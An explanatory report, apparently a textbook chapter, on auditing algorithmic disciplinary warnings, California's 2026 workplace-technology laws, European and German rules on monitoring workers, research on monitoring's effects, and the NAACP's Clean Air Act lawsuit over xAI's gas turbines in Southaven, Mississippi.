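Better reviewers would help least, because so few errors reach them. Telling everyone would take little effort and fix eight more errors. Reviewing every warning would fix by far the most, but at ten minutes each it would take about 167 hours a year. The reviewers would also see nine correct warnings for every wrong one, usually without a worker's account of what happened, and might start to approve them automatically. If their accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, they would correct only 20 errors, the same number as if the depot had just told everyone. The managers could keep the reviews useful by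 asking each worker for an explanation first.

None of this would be obvious from the depot's complaint records. Suppose 45 workers whose warnings were correct also complained and lost. The managers could truthfully report that they upheld 12 of 60 complaints, and an outsider might think that only 1.2% of warnings were wrong. An auditor should therefore demand the figures that the complaint records don't show.

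| Figure | At the depot | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all warnings that are wrong | 10% | Have someone independent check a random sample, including warnings that nobody challenged |
| Share of workers who know how to complain | 60% | Ask workers; don't count letters sent |
| Share of informed, wrongly warned workers who complain | 25% | Compare the sample with the complaint records, separately for each shift, type of contract and first language |
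| Share of wrong warnings that reviewers correct | 80% | Mix old files with known errors into their normal work |
| Share of all wrong warnings that the process corrects | 12% | Divide the number of corrections by the estimated number of wrong warnings |

The auditor also needs to know how long complaints take, whether workers lose pay while they wait, and which rules managers have changed because of complaints. Without a record of rule changes, a depot that cancels the same mistaken warning every week could appear to have an excellent appeals process.

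The random sample is the most important item, and the one managers are least likely to have already. If an independent checker looks at 100 warnings and finds 10 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. That range is wide, but even its lower end is about four times the rate implied by the complaint records.

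## Monitoring people at work

The depot's complaints process starts only after the software has issued a warning. By then the depot has been recording the worker's scans for months, and managers have already decided what counts as idling. Employment law can protect workers before a system starts, while it runs, or after it has led to a decision against them. California's new laws mostly apply after the decision. German workers have most of their power before a system starts, but only if they have a works council. Employees elect the council to represent them, and the employer sometimes needs its agreement.

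### California's four laws

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on technology at work, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored. One of them, SB 947, bans employers from relying *solely* on software to decide to fire someone, starting on 1 July 2027. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban more broadly, as one on relying on AI for that decision.

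SB 947 covers software that uses AI, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, sets four main rules:

- An employer may not rely solely on such software to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- An employer that relies primarily on the software must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
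- When it announces the decision, the employer must give the employee a separate, plain-language notice that it relied primarily on the software and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must include a human contact.
- The employee may ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the software used.

The law does not define "primarily" or "disciplinary". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers a bonus. An employer could argue that a lost bonus is about pay, not discipline. The law also lets the person who corroborates a decision use the same data that produced it, so that person may repeat the software's mistake.

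The other three laws set no start date, so they take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

AB 1331 bans employers from using surveillance tools to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms, and generally lets employees leave such tools outside. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* describes an earlier version that would also have covered locker rooms, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias, and barred employers from recording how often workers went there. The signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) instead allows employers to check when someone enters and leaves a bathroom.

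SB 951 adds to an existing duty to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the employer must now state how many jobs it is replacing, which tasks it will automate, and what kind of technology it will use. The duty applies at sites with at least 75 people when 50 or more lose their jobs within 30 days, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). A depot that replaced 40 pickers with robots would not have to tell them anything under this law. A larger employer could blame falling sales and omit these details. The first version of the bill would have required 90 days' notice as well as these details, and barred dismissals in the meantime, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026).

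The fourth law, AB 1883, deals with software that reads emotions.

### What employers objected to

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have required employers to tell workers and job applicants that they were using decision software, and restricted the use of customer ratings. His veto message criticised "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He thought customer ratings could help employers reward good work, and that lawmakers should target specific abuses. He also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy rules worked before adding another law.

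SB 947 left out the advance notice and the rules on job applicants. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it, arguing that it covered low-risk software, exposed small employers to expensive lawsuits, and would discourage tools that might reduce bias. The coalition had a good point about the March 2026 draft, which required an independent investigation whenever software "assisted" a decision. According to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), the coalition argued that the duty was the same whether the software contributed 1% of the decision or 99%. It also feared that employers would have to disclose confidential witness interviews. Cities and counties complained that nobody had shown them examples of misuse by public employers. Uber and Lyft argued that separate rules already covered their drivers' loss of access to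 the apps.

Lawmakers conceded most of this. Over the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), they removed independent contractors from the bill's coverage, dropped workers' right to sue for damages, and replaced a copy of 12 months of a worker's data with a description of it. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Workers may still be able to enforce it indirectly through an older statute, the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for many of the state's labour penalties, but no court has yet decided whether that Act applies to this law.

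The case for the law was also weaker than its supporters suggested. The unions cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers and a fifth of those let it decide alone. A website's poll can't establish how often software fires people. The Senate committee's analysis retells the story of a Mr Diallo, whose manager was laid off before renewing his contract in a new computer system. The system locked him out, security escorted him from the building, and the company took three weeks to work out why. The final law might not help someone like him, because he may not count as an employee and the system seems to have acted on a missing renewal rather than a score or recommendation.

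### Notice before a system starts

Another California bill, AB 1898, would have given workers the early warning that SB 947 lacks. It would have required employers to give workers written notice at least 90 days before first using an AI tool to monitor them or help make decisions about them. The notice had to cover the tool's purpose, the data it collected, any quotas it set, and the possible penalties for missing them. The employer could not use the tool until workers had signed for the notice, so an employer could reasonably fear that one worker would hold up the whole site. The Assembly's appropriations committee held the bill on 14 May 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 1898*, 2026), and it went no further.

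California's privacy rules fill part of the gap from 1 January 2027. According to Littler, an employment law firm, they generally cover medium-sized and large for-profit employers that use technology to make decisions about workers without meaningful human involvement. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, says these employers have to explain beforehand why and how they use the technology, and how a worker can opt out. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* notes that an employer needn't offer the opt-out if it lets workers appeal. The rules apply to significant decisions such as suspension, dismissal and pay, so they probably don't cover a warning with no immediate consequences for the worker.

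An employer that takes SB 947 seriously and appoints an effective reviewer no longer has to give the advance notice that the privacy rules require. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a decision falls outside those rules if a reviewer understands the output, weighs it with other information and has authority to change the result. An employer whose reviewer is careless should still give notice, but doing so would mean admitting that its reviews are inadequate.

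Workers in most other US states have fewer protections. Since 2022, New York has required employers to tell new employees in writing that the employer may monitor their phone, email and internet use, and to get a signed acknowledgement. Signing doesn't give employees a right to refuse the monitoring.

### Software that reads emotions

AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). The May version also restricted facial recognition and inferences from the way people walk, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026). The California Farm Bureau's *Labor, Technology and Regulatory Bills Move to Appropriations Suspense* had warned that the bill would limit safety and productivity tools, and the final version is much shorter.

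Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it would not cover software that infers anger from an employee's typed messages. California's ban has no such limit and should cover that software if it uses AI and counts as a surveillance tool.

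Both laws leave room for safety, but California's wording is less clear. *AB 1883* (GovBuddy, 2026) allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety" without stating whether those tools may infer emotions. The AI Act treats tiredness and pain as physical states rather than emotions, so it would allow a camera in one of the depot's vans to detect that a driver was falling asleep. If the supplier added a score for irritability and called it a safety feature, a European employer would have to show that the score was necessary for safety, while a Californian employer might argue that calling it a safety feature was enough.

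The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the ban, while California's penalty is at most $500 per violation. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the Senate removed workers' right to sue under AB 1883. The signed text still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty, so lawyers will probably argue about whether workers can sue.

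### Consent and proportionality in Europe

Under the GDPR, an employer can't usually make monitoring lawful by getting workers' consent, because people who depend on the employer for their wages can rarely refuse freely. The regulators' guidelines allow exceptions. For example, if a film crew is recording in part of an office, the employer can ask the people who sit there for consent, as long as anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. The depot doesn't fit this exception because it can't offer its pickers an equivalent job without a scanner.

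Employers therefore tend to rely on their own legitimate interests, which means showing that the monitoring is necessary and that workers' interests don't outweigh it. The results are hard to predict, even when the regulation is the same and the scanners are much alike. In December 2023, the French regulator fined Amazon's warehouse company €32 million, partly because measuring interruptions so precisely could force workers to justify every short break. Amazon appealed. Ten months earlier, a court in Hanover had overturned a German regulator's ban and allowed Amazon to keep collecting scanner data minute by minute at its warehouse in Winsen. The court accepted that the company needed the data to move staff between tasks and to give them feedback.

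The European Court of Human Rights gave national courts a more general test in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a messaging account to answer customers. His employer, which banned private use of its computers, recorded his messages for about a week, including some to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him. The court held by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. They should have considered:

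- whether the employer told him beforehand that it might monitor him, and how
- how much it monitored, and how intrusively
- whether it had good reasons
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what it did with the results, and what happened to him
- whether he had adequate safeguards, particularly against the employer reading his messages without warning

A ban on private messages was not enough, because an employer can't reduce employees' private social life at work to nothing. But courts weigh the six factors together, so an employer can fail one and still win. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras above supermarket tills, although nobody had told the cashiers about them. The manager had good grounds to suspect large thefts, and the filming lasted only ten days. A depot that recorded everybody indefinitely in case someone was slow would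 have a much weaker argument.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act will add a duty for employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Like the Act's other duties for such systems, it now starts in December 2027. The employer doesn't need anyone's agreement, so a letter on Friday about software that starts on Monday could be enough, unless national law requires more.

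### The power of a German works council

German law does require more. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The rule, which dates from 1972, applies whether or not the software counts as AI, so it covers a simple ten-minute threshold.

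If the employer and the works council can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Its decision is binding, though a court can review it. An employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a decision risks a court order to stop. The works council can therefore bargain over what the scanner records, who sees the results, how long the depot keeps them, and whether a supervisor may use them in a warning. Since 2021, when the council has to assess AI, it has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense without first proving that it needs one.

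The right concerns monitoring, so it doesn't cover every use of AI. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found that the employer wasn't monitoring the employees because it couldn't see what they typed.

There are also limits to what a works council can agree to. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a conciliation board's decision that allowed an insurance company to record each claims worker's output continuously and compare it with their colleagues'. The court ruled that the scheme put staff under constant pressure and intruded too far into their personal rights. The depot's scoring looks rather similar, although its managers would cite the Hanover judgment.

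Most German workplaces have no works council, because one is formed only if employees organise an election. Fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces has one, but these tend to be larger, so works councils cover roughly two-fifths of private-sector employees. A depot with 400 workers may well have one, but if it doesn't, only the managers have to agree to the monitoring software.

### Platform workers

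The EU's Platform Work Directive gives couriers, ride-hailing drivers and others who are assigned work by apps some of the strongest rights in this area. Many of these rights apply even to the self-employed. A platform must explain its monitoring and decision systems to workers by their first working day. It may not process data about their emotional state, their private conversations or anything they do while they aren't working, and it may not try to predict whether they will join a union. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons for the decision and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks.

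The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives. Representatives can consult an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country has to pay for one. These rules don't cover a warehouse picker who works for an ordinary employer, even if the software is identical.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It is too early to say which states met the deadline in full. States report their laws to the Commission, which then has to check whether each law covers the whole directive. The Commission normally takes a month or two to open its first cases against late states. A national law on the subject doesn't prove compliance. Spain has presumed since 2021 that delivery riders are employees, and its works councils can learn how algorithms affect working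 conditions, but the directive also covers other platform work and includes more rights. In a state that is late, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

### What monitoring does to workers

Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples, covering more than 23,000 people, in a meta-analysis published in *Personnel Psychology*. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance on average, although employers often assume it does. They also found that monitoring increased stress, whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes towards employers that monitored them more openly and less invasively.

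A separate meta-analysis by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) found practically no correlation between monitoring and performance (-0.01) and a small one between monitoring and stress (0.11). Monitoring therefore accounts for only about 1% (0.11 squared) of the differences in stress between people. Many of the samples came from laboratories, where participants only complete a short task, so the figures may understate the effects on a picker who can lose a job.

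An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. In a study in Kenya published in 2024, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and David Schönholzer fitted tracking devices to minibuses and randomly chose which owners could see the data. The owners who could see it changed their drivers' contracts, the drivers worked harder and took fewer risks with the vehicles, and the businesses made more money. Because the choice was random, access to the data very probably caused these changes. The owners had previously had almost no idea what their drivers were doing, unlike managers of a warehouse with supervisors on the floor.

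American truck drivers responded differently. From December 2017, most had to log their hours with an electronic device instead of on paper. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) found that drivers broke the limits on hours less often, but accidents didn't fall, and drivers at small firms committed more offences such as speeding, probably because they were trying to cover the same distance in fewer hours. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers, because the rule applied to firms even if they didn't want the devices. It also suggests checking whether pickers at the depot skip safety checks to meet the ten-minute limit, since doing so would improve the scores.

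Surveys of workers mostly show correlations. Paul Glavin, Alex Bierman and Scott Schieman (2024) surveyed about 3,500 Canadian workers and found that those who felt more closely watched reported more distress and less job satisfaction. Surveillance may have caused both, partly by increasing pressure and reducing autonomy. But employers may also monitor workers in bad jobs more closely, and unhappy people may notice the monitoring more.

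### Whether a say at work helps

Managers sometimes fear that works councils block new technology, and the evidence is mixed. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with a works council had somewhat less digital technology than similar ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding jobs, workplaces with a council had more, perhaps because councils welcomed machines that made the work less strenuous. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that workplaces across Europe with employee representation tended to have more advanced technology. These studies mainly compare workplaces that differ in many other ways, and they don't show whether workers liked how their employer used the technology.

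The best-known evidence on AI itself is a 2022 OECD survey of about 5,300 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. Among workers who used AI, those whose employers consulted workers about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. This is a correlation too, and employers that consult workers may also train them better and pay them more.

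Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady (2023) studied call centres in Germany and Norway, where worker representatives used their legal rights to limit individual monitoring and its use in discipline. In a separate survey of US call centres, O'Brady and Doellgast found that workers who thought their union had more influence over monitoring reported less emotional exhaustion. This is a correlation, so it can't prove that the union's influence reduced exhaustion.

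The strongest causal evidence is less encouraging, though it isn't about AI. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer studied Finnish laws that gave workers representatives on company boards in 1991 and extended representation on the shop floor in 2008. They compared covered and uncovered firms before and after each change. The laws had at most small positive effects on job quality and none on how often people quit. The representatives mostly helped workers and managers share information and had little power to overrule management. A German works council can withhold its agreement to monitoring software, so its effect could be larger, but nobody has shown that in a comparable study.

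### One warning in two countries

Suppose a picker takes 11 minutes to walk from the farthest aisle to the bathroom and back, and the depot's software proposes a warning. The table compares a depot in California after July 2027 with one in Germany that has a works council.

| Stage | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software starts | A written description of any quota; possibly a privacy notice | The works council has to agree, or a conciliation board decides |
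| During the shift | The picker can usually leave the scanner outside the bathroom | Monitoring has to be proportionate and follow the works agreement |
| The software proposes a warning | Someone must corroborate it if the depot relies primarily on the software | Any check the works agreement requires; Article 22 if the effects are serious enough |
| The picker receives it | A notice and, on request, a description of the data | Access to the data and the personnel file |
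| The picker disputes it | A person to contact, but no right to a new decision | Can add a reply to the file, complain through the works council, or ask a court to have an unjustified warning removed |
| A third warning leads to dismissal | Most employers can dismiss without giving a reason | The depot has to hear the works council first and, in most cases, justify the dismissal if the worker sues |

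In California, the right to leave the scanner behind doesn't stop the 11 minutes from counting as idle time, because a scanner left outside the bathroom records no scans. The picker may have a better argument under an older law on warehouse quotas, which forbids employers to punish workers for missing a quota that prevents them from taking the time to reach and use the bathroom. The employer would probably reply that a limit on idle time isn't a quota.

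Corroboration can also become a formality. The supervisor opens the log, sees an 11-minute gap, and approves the warning in three seconds. The output was accurate, and SB 947 doesn't require the supervisor to ask whether the warning was fair. The supervisor could also add "I have also noticed this worker is slow", which would let the depot argue that it hadn't relied primarily on the software and owed no notice. The depot would have to prove that in a legal case, but a picker who never gets a notice may not know there is anything to report. The law also sets no deadline for describing the data, and a reply such as "scan times, 14 May" might pass as a description.

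If the depot sent none of the notices for 1,000 warnings a year, and each counted as a separate $500 violation, it would owe $500,000. Reviewing every warning properly would take 167 hours a year and cost about $6,700 at $40 an hour. That would be cheaper than risking the penalty if the depot thought it had more than about a 1.3% chance of paying the full amount. The Labor Commissioner may enforce the law but doesn't have to, so the managers' estimate of that chance matters more than the $500 penalty per violation.

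A German works council can become a formality if it signs a broad agreement on "performance management software" and never hears about an update that cuts a threshold from ten minutes to eight. The agreement should therefore list the data, thresholds and permitted uses, and require a new agreement when any of them changes. Representatives also need paid time and an expert they chose themselves, or they will depend on the supplier's presentation.

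Even a good works council has less power over individual cases. It cannot veto a warning. Before dismissing a worker, the depot must give the council its reasons and normally wait up to a week for an answer. A dismissal without this step is void, but the depot can go ahead even if the council objects. The worker then has three weeks to sue. Many such cases end in a settlement, so a worker who was probably right may receive some money but still lose the job.

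A union at a Californian depot could bargain over the threshold too. It could also waive SB 947 completely, in a contract that sets pay and working conditions and includes "protection from algorithmic management", another term the law doesn't define. In return, the union could get something better, such as a rule that no warning may rest on scanner data alone. Without a union, the picker can ask for a description of the 11 minutes, but none of the four laws gives the picker a way to get the ten-minute limit changed.

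## Siting data centres and other AI infrastructure near communities

Environmental and planning law can give people who live near a data centre a say before construction starts, while employment law and the GDPR do little for them. But waiting for residents to have their say can cost a company a lot of money, and companies have several ways to build without waiting.

### Three parts of environmental justice

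In 1982, residents of Warren County, a poor and mostly Black part of North Carolina, lay down in the road to stop trucks carrying contaminated soil to a new landfill. They lost, but their protest helped start the US environmental justice movement. Early researchers mostly studied who lived near pollution. In *Defining Environmental Justice* (2007), the political theorist David Schlosberg argued that the movement wanted more than a fairer distribution of pollution, and distinguished three kinds of justice.

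Distribution concerns who bears the harm and who gets the benefits. Procedure concerns who takes part in the decision, and whether they have the information and power to affect it. Recognition concerns whether the people in charge treat everyone as having equal standing. Officials fail to treat residents this way when they say that one more chimney won't matter because the neighbourhood is already industrial.

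A company could fit excellent filters and pay every household $1,000, but agree the deal in secret. That might be fair distribution, but it is an unfair procedure. A council could also hold five open hearings and still approve a fourth power plant in the district that already has three. For a proposed site, the checklist is therefore:

- **Distribution:** What are people here already exposed to, what would the site add, and who would get the electricity, taxes and jobs?
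- **Procedure:** When do residents find out, and what can officials still refuse at that point?
- **Recognition:** Whose evidence counts, and do any affected people live outside the area that the deciding body represents?

People have long argued about whether pollution and poverty occur together because industry chooses poor neighbourhoods or because poor people move to where pollution has made homes cheap. Paul Mohai and Robin Saha (2015) looked at US neighbourhoods before and after hazardous waste facilities opened, and found that the facilities tended to go where poor and minority residents already lived. Data centres don't always follow that pattern. The world's largest cluster is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in the US. Officials therefore have to work out who bears the burdens of each site separately.

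### The turbines at Southaven

The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in south Memphis, Tennessee. Gaffney explains in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that the grid couldn't supply enough electricity as soon as xAI wanted it, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It put them in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi.

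In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Without a permit application, residents had nothing to read or comment on. Most of the dates below come from the *Complaint* (2026) by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation with members near the plant.

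| Date | What happened | What residents could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 July 2025 | xAI told the regulator its plans, and the regulator replied that it needed no permit | Nothing from a permit notice, because there was no application |
| 1 August 2025 | The first three turbines were on site | As above |
| 10 September 2025 | The plan had grown to 18 turbines | As above; the number was in an email from a consultant to the regulator |
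| 31 October 2025 | Aerial images showed 18 turbines, at least nine of them running | A count from the air |
| 3 January 2026 | At least 27 turbines were on site | Another count from the air |
| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech | The emails, which the NAACP attached to its complaint |
| July 2026 | The regulator counted 69 turbines | An official total |

Gaffney reports that the July count was more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Black fabric on the fence hides most of the plant from neighbours, but they hear a noise that Gaffney compares to a plane that is always taking off. Taylor Logsdon lives nearby with her husband and children. Their mortgage is about $500 a month, and she doesn't think the family could afford to move.

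### What the two sides say about the air

The NAACP alleges that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. It also estimates 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a source like this one needs a major-source permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, and the alleged total is almost seven times that. The threshold is 10 tons for a single hazardous pollutant such as formaldehyde.

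These figures are estimates of what the plant could emit, which is the quantity used in the permit rules, and they don't show how much pollution anyone has breathed. They are also out of date because the plant has grown. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a newer allegation of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

xAI denies that the turbines have harmed air quality. In a court brief that Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) summarises, the company points out that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It says its monitoring data and modelling show that the turbines won't change this. The NAACP replies that local monitors have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. Both claims about ozone could be true,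 because an area's official status can lag behind its monitors. Neither answers the question that matters most to the nearest households, which is how much they breathe compared with people across town. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is one of the two groups representing the NAACP.

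About 39% of Southaven's residents are Black, as are more than half of those in neighbouring Horn Lake. Some of the people who may breathe the exhaust live in Tennessee and can't vote for anyone who oversees the Mississippi regulator, so even a fair procedure inside Mississippi would leave them out.

### The government's attempt to end the case

In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* asked the court to let the federal government join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI and to dismiss the suit permanently. Mississippi's governor also wanted it dismissed, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The federal government argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had rejected the NAACP's reading of the law, and that the Constitution leaves such enforcement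 decisions to the executive. It also cited national security, because the military uses Grok.

In *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig finds a gap in the enforcement argument. A government that declines to enforce a rule usually accepts that the rule applies, but here regulators had never required xAI to seek the permits. In January 2026 the EPA had also written, in a related rule, that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary.

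On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but could not dismiss it. She reasoned that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments choose not to enforce the Act (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). A week earlier, xAI had backed a government appeal to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, over the judge's delay in deciding. xAI told the court that the military relied on Grok for targeting, and that Grok would effectively stop working if the turbines did. On 23 October the government asked Judge Brown to declare that the suit can't continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

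National security might be a good reason to keep a data centre running, but it is a weaker reason to leave out pollution controls. The NAACP alleges that 13 of the 27 turbines, mostly the larger models, lack catalytic equipment that can remove much of the nitrogen oxide from their exhaust. A court could in principle let the turbines run temporarily on condition that the company fits better controls.

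### The ruling on xAI's own arguments

xAI had asked the judge to dismiss the case on three grounds, and on 30 October she rejected all of them.

One of xAI's arguments for dismissing the case was that the NAACP had no right to sue. In US federal courts, people normally have to show that the defendant has injured them in a way the court could remedy, and an association can rely on injuries to its members. The NAACP described a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night, and a couple five and a half miles away who invite their family over less often. xAI objected that the NAACP wanted to sue "on behalf of others", according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). The judge held that the Clean Air Act gave the NAACP standing to sue.

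The second was that the turbines were "mobile sources", like cars and trains, which don't need this kind of permit. Greenberg Traurig notes that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, and the NAACP alleges that they stand on concrete pads. The judge found that the plant isn't a mobile source under federal rules, which Mississippi's air quality plan adopts. According to Stan, the judge accepted that the regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that this didn't bind the court. The regulator's advice may still help xAI if the court sets a penalty, since judges can consider good-faith efforts to comply.

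Finally, xAI argued that suits like this one are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the judge's reply that people who bring such suits sue in their own name over harm to themselves.

Neither October ruling decides whether xAI broke the law or whether anyone became ill. The rulings came almost 15 months after the first turbines arrived. On 6 May, the NAACP had asked for an emergency order to stop the turbines, according to Mississippi Free Press' *xAI Gas Turbines Causing Harm in Southaven, NAACP Argues*. In mid-October, xAI still described the hearing on that request as "looming".

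### Procedures that neighbours can use

**Environmental review.** A US federal agency usually has to study a project's environmental effects before funding or permitting it. A private data centre on private land may need neither federal funding nor a federal permit, in which case there is no federal review. Some states, such as California, require their own reviews. An agency doesn't have to reject a project because the review finds environmental harm.

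**Permit hearings.** A company that wants to build a major source of air pollution must show by modelling that the source won't breach air quality standards, and must use the best available pollution controls. Mississippi must also let the public see and comment on the application. This is the most useful procedure for most neighbours because officials can still change the design. A company that claims an exemption avoids both the public comments and the pollution controls.

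The Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision lets people sue polluters themselves. For most breaches they must first give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing its own case in court. The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. Almost all of any penalty would go to the US Treasury, although the Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such penalties can help neighbours by deterring the polluter.

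Fines may not deter a data centre operator. Gaffney cites an estimate from the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower figure, the 495 megawatts in the complaint would bring in about $13.6 million a day. One maximum fine is less than 1% of that. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the fines would total about a quarter of it. An order to stop the turbines is therefore a much greater threat to the company than a fine.

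Residents seeking compensation need a different kind of case. In June, Southaven residents filed a proposed class action against xAI and SpaceX over the plant's noise and its effect on their homes' value, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies have asked the court to dismiss several claims.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 UN treaty that covers most of Europe and parts of Central Asia but not the US, gives the public the right to get environmental information, take part in decisions, and go to court. Governments have to let people take part early, "when all options are open", and take due account of what they say, but residents can't veto a project. The treaty doesn't list data centres, but it does list power plants with a heat input of at least 50 megawatts, a threshold the Southaven plant in the US would far exceed. Authorities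 may withhold commercial secrets, but not information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

A European regulator could still wrongly exempt a plant, and residents would then have to sue, as in Mississippi. Under the treaty, suing must not be prohibitively expensive. In England, for example, an individual who loses such a case normally pays no more than £5,000 of the other side's costs.

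### Building before the hearing

A hearing is much less useful after the company has signed contracts and poured concrete. Companies and officials can legally arrange for it to happen that late.

Data centre projects can start with a confidentiality agreement. In Arizona, Pima County agreed in June 2025 to sell and rezone 290 acres for a data centre called Project Blue. County officials had signed confidentiality agreements, and residents learned only afterwards, from a local news outlet, that the planned user was Amazon. The sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined. In The Dalles, Oregon, the city went to court to stop a newspaper from finding out how much water Google used. The city released the records after about a year, and they showed that Google's data centres had used more than a quarter of the city's water.

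Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A landowner who knows that Amazon is the buyer will ask for more money, and a competitor could learn where a rival plans to expand. Those reasons justify withholding the buyer's name until the sale, but not how much water the site will use or what it will emit into the air. A council could refuse to sign any agreement that hides those figures.

Temporary equipment can have the same effect. When Mississippi approved permits for permanent turbines at Southaven in March 2026, the temporary ones had already been there for months. Mississippi Today puts the number of permanent turbines at 41 and reports that one of the NAACP's legal teams has appealed against the permits. When the permanent turbines were delayed, the regulator let some of the temporary ones stay for five more months, Lin reports, so a turbine with a 12-month limit could run for 17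 months. xAI says that the turbines really are temporary, that a state order sets a removal date for each one, and that it has already removed nearly a dozen.

The longer a plant runs, the stronger the argument for letting it keep running. xAI now argues that a shutdown would cost it billions of dollars and affect hundreds of millions of users. It could not have argued this in July 2025, when it had no turbines in Southaven. Courts and regulators should give little weight to costs that a company took on while it knew its permits were in dispute. Otherwise, they will reward the companies that build fastest.

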